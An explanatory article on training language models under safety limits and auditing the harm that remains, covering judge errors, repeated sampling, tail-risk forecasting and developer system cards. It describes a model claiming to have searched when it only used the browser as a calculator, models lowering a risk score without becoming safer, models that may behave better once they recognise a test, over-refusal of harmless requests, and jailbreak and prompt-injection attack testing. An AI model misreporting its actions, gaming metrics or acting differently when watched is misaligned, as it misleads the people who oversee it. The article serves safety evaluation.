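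RePO should refuse harmless requests less often, because it doesn't push safe responses to be even safer. But Peng and colleagues evaluated it on harmful or misleading requests, so their results don't show how often it refuses harmless ones.

Strict limits cause a similar problem in robotics. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that small penalties tend to leave a policy unsafe, while large ones make it too cautious to finish its task. In their example, an agent can earn a reward only by passing through a state where one of two actions is harmful. A method that makes the largest possible safety improvement at every step learns to avoid the state instead of choosing the safe action there. A language model could fail in the same way by refusing every question about medication instead of learning which ones it can answer safely.

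Wagner and colleagues require only a fixed fraction of the largest safety improvement available at each step, which leaves room to improve the reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an ideal version of this method still reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost. They tested a practical version on simulated tasks, but a language-model version would need its own tests.

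### Rare violations and new prompts

As harm becomes rare, reinforcement learning has fewer harmful examples to learn from. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a batch of 128 responses has about a 12% chance of containing at least one harmful response. The other batches do nothing to reduce harm, however large the penalty is.

RePO's penalty at least stays high between violations, so a rare harmful response gets the full penalty when it appears. An ordinary multiplier would fall while the policy was within its limit. SafeDPO's advantage is that it trains on stored pairs, which still include harmful responses that the model no longer produces.

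The margin $\Delta$ keeps those pairs useful. The strength of the update for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta - g)$. When the gap $g$ reaches 5, the update is at 0.7% of its maximum strength without a margin and 99.3% with a margin of 10. But a margin of 50 was too large and made the model less helpful, probably because training kept lowering the probability of harmful responses long after they had become unlikely.

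Neither approach covers harmful responses that never appear in training, and unseen prompts are a bigger problem. Peng and colleagues define a safe model as one that is safe on a particular dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, RePO's Alpaca-7B model responded safely to 94% of prompts from its own dataset but only 67% of prompts from the four other datasets. InferenceGuard can check its answer to any prompt, but the check is only as reliable as its scorer is on that prompt. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

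A team that trains for a limit on every response can therefore promise users only a low rate of harm on a specified kind of prompt. It would have to test that promise on new prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues do for an average limit. If InferenceGuard's 100% result covers all 3,400 prompts in its test set, then the failure rate on similar prompts, as judged by the same scorer, is below about 0.09% with 95% confidence.

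## Measuring which harmful outputs remain

A team can't tell from a low harm rate on a specified kind of prompt which prompts produce the harm, how severe it is, or whether a user can get it by asking again. To find out, the team has to audit the finished model.

### Six measurements

The audit needs prompts and a judge that were not used in training. RePO's cost model, for example, rated the Alpaca-7B model's responses safe 24 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did.

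The team first samples one response to each of many harmful prompts, using the sampling settings users will get. It then samples about 20 responses to each of a smaller set of harmful prompts, and finally tests the model on harmless prompts.

| Measurement | How to compute it | What the other measurements can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Average cost of all responses | Whether an average limit still holds under a new scorer |
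| Harm rate | Share of responses judged harmful | Harm that very safe responses offset in the mean |
| Harm rate by category | The same share for each type of request | One weak category among many strong ones |
| Tail cost | Mean cost of the worst 1% or 2% | How severe the failures are |
| Repeated samples | Share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 20 | Whether failures are spread over prompts or concentrated |
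| Benign refusals | Share of harmless requests refused | Safety that comes from refusing too much |

Suppose 1,000 prompts are split evenly across ten categories and 20 responses are harmful. The overall harm rate is 2%, but if all 20 fall in the self-harm category, the rate in that category is 20%.

Two models with the same 2% harm rate can also differ in how severe their harmful responses are. If harmful responses have a cost of +1 in one model and +12 in the other, and safe responses have the same cost in both, the mean costs differ by only 0.22, which is less than the standard error of 0.32 in the earlier example with 1,000 responses. The mean cost of the worst 2% of responses differs by 11.

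Refusals of legitimate requests matter because they can make a model less useful even as it improves on every harm measurement. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### The same harm rate on different prompts

Consider two models that each give harmful answers 2% of the time. One fails 2% of the time on every prompt, while the other always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. If $p_x$ is the chance of a harmful answer to prompt $x$, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in $k$ independent tries is

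$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1 - p_x)^k\big]$$

| | Fails 2% of the time on every prompt | Always fails on 2% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Prompts with a harmful answer in 20 tries | 33% | 2% |
| Prompts with a harmful answer in 100 tries | 87% | 2% |
| Prompts with two harmful answers in two tries | 0.04% | 2% |

A 2% limit on the average harm rate allows both models. A 2% limit on the harm rate for each prompt allows only the model whose failures are spread evenly across prompts, and a per-response limit allows neither.

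Which model is more dangerous depends on how people use it. If failures are spread evenly across prompts, anyone who keeps retrying will eventually get a harmful answer to any prompt. Concentrated failures are easier to find and fix, but until they are fixed, everyone who sends one of the affected prompts gets a harmful answer.

The team needs two responses per prompt to distinguish the two models. Over 1,000 prompts, it should expect both responses to be harmful on about 20 prompts if failures are concentrated and on fewer than one if they are evenly spread.

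Real models have many prompts with a small but positive chance of harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy response, which always takes the most likely next token, with 10,000 random samples per request:

| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
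|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A large service may receive a common request 10,000 times from different users. The greedy test also misses differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score the same on it but differ by ten points after repeated sampling.

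### How judge errors distort the results

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, and each prompt is sampled 10,000 times, it will flag at least one response for about 63% of prompts even if no response is harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges can make mistakes. But their judge flagged only 18% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms alone probably don't explain the much higher figures for the other models.

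Errors matter more as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a judge catches 72% of harmful responses, as the main judge in *Safety as a Budget* did, and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the true harm rate is $h$, the measured rate is

$$0.72\,h + 0.01\,(1 - h)$$

A true rate of 2% gives a measured rate of 2.4%, which is close only because the missed harms and false alarms nearly cancel out. If training then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the measured rate falls only by about half, to 1.1%.

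The same judge would also make the two models in the central example look more alike. With 20 tries per prompt and independent errors, it would flag about 39% of prompts for the model with evenly spread failures and 20% for the one with concentrated failures, instead of the correct 33% and 2%.

Human reviewers can remove most false alarms by checking every flagged response. To estimate how many harms the judge misses, they also need to label a random sample of the responses it passed. Without that sample, the audit would miss the harms that the judge consistently fails to flag. At a true harm rate of 2%, about 6 of every 1,000 responses that this judge passed would be harmful.

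### When the test finds no failures

If $n$ independent responses are all safe, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 responses contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day could pass this test and still produce as many as 300 harmful answers a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million responses without a failure.

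The responses also have to come from enough different prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others, and a team samples 20 responses to each of 50 prompts. There is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of the failing prompts, in which case all 1,000 responses will be safe. If failures may be concentrated in this way, the test provides only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the harm rate is 5.8%. The audit therefore measures the harm rate with one response to each of many prompts and uses repeated samples only to see how failures are distributed.

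For a single prompt, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. They then sample from this version and correct for how much more likely it made each response:

$$\hat p_x = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

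Here $q$ is the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives one 5% of the time. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 25 harmful responses. If each has a weight of 0.002, the estimate is $25 \times 0.002 / 500$, or one in 10,000. With the original model, 500 samples would have a 95% chance of including no harmful responses.

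In tests, this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which the team that trained the model has. The unsafe version must also produce every kind of harm that the original does. If it rarely produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

The worst prompt among a million will probably be worse than any prompt in a test of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how much worse by extrapolating from the test prompts most likely to produce harm.

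They estimate each test prompt's probability $p$ of eliciting the behavior and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value is nearly linear in that value at the high end. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 elicits harm with a probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 with a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, the logarithm of $p$ shrinks in magnitude by a third. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is a probability of 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

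Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 34% of forecasts were too low.

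The forecasts were much closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, in a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution.

A later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), shows that the method can fail on real prompts. It used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

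The forecast can be too low because the test missed a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that works on the model, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of including no such prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include about 20. When the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The forecast can also be too low when scores rise faster than a straight line.

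Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can lower its risk score without becoming safer, and they recommend also checking the model with measurements that were not used in training. In one experiment, the score covered only the first token of a reply. An untrained model leaked a secret password in 388 sampled replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token, outside the part the score covered. After training, the separate measurements found no leaks.

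In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast the overall rate of misbehavior instead of the worst case. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last response and have the new model write one. A grader counts the failures, and the same grader later checks conversations with the released model.

For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, predicted it correctly in 7. Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

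The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

The same grader measures both rates, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader recognizes every harm. The method also can't find a failure that never appears in the simulation. Williams and colleagues point out that one million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

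### Rewording and attacks

Rewording a prompt can change its risk of producing a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to defeat the safety training. Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 such paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 19% for one paraphrase of that request. Sampling a single prompt many times measures the risk of only that wording, so an audit should include several paraphrases.

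Attackers also search for wordings that get a model to produce harmful outputs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a rate depends on who wrote the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models do worse on its fixed jailbreak tests partly because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. To test whether Astra also resists new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

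The same shift also makes forecasts less accurate. In a version of Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the test contained only the mildest attacks and deployment contained stronger ones. This raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83.

Attack tests can also look different from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real traffic. It labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated deployment conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured harm rate could be too low. A team therefore needs realistic prompts to estimate how often users will see harm, and attacks to find out how much effort it takes to cause harm.

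### What developers publish

Major developers already report several of these measurements, mostly as averages over a set of prompts. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on single-turn harmful requests. The failure rate was therefore about 2.2%, close to the one in the central example, and either pattern of failure could produce this average. The harmless response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that failures were almost three times as common.

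Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate tests for single-turn harmful requests, single-turn benign requests and longer conversations. The executive summary says that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but failed somewhat more often than other recent Claude models on single-turn harmful requests. The summary doesn't break these results down by prompt or attempt.

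OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra responds safely to difficult prompts in several safety categories, and charts safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests. It ran these tests without the product's additional safeguards and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

OpenAI's mental health tests use simulated conversations and report the share of the model's messages that are safe. If each conversation had 20 model messages and 2% of all model messages were unsafe, from 2% to 40% of conversations could contain an unsafe message.

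The Astra card does break some attack results down by attempt. In one jailbreak test, the model passes only if it resists every attack in a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which text from a website or file is meant to take control of the model. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

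If every scenario were equally vulnerable, an 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. It could also mean that 8.5% of scenarios fail on the first attempt and the others never do. OpenAI plots the results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which helps distinguish these cases, because the success rate rises with more attempts only if some scenarios that withstand the first attempt fail on a later one. The same plot for ordinary harmful requests would show how much risk comes from people asking again.

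Both companies describe their training in general terms. OpenAI says its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and to follow its written guidelines. Anthropic says its post-training aims to align the model's behavior with the values in Claude's constitution. Neither description includes a limit on cost, a threshold or a multiplier, so readers can't use the published harm rates to compare average and per-response constraints.
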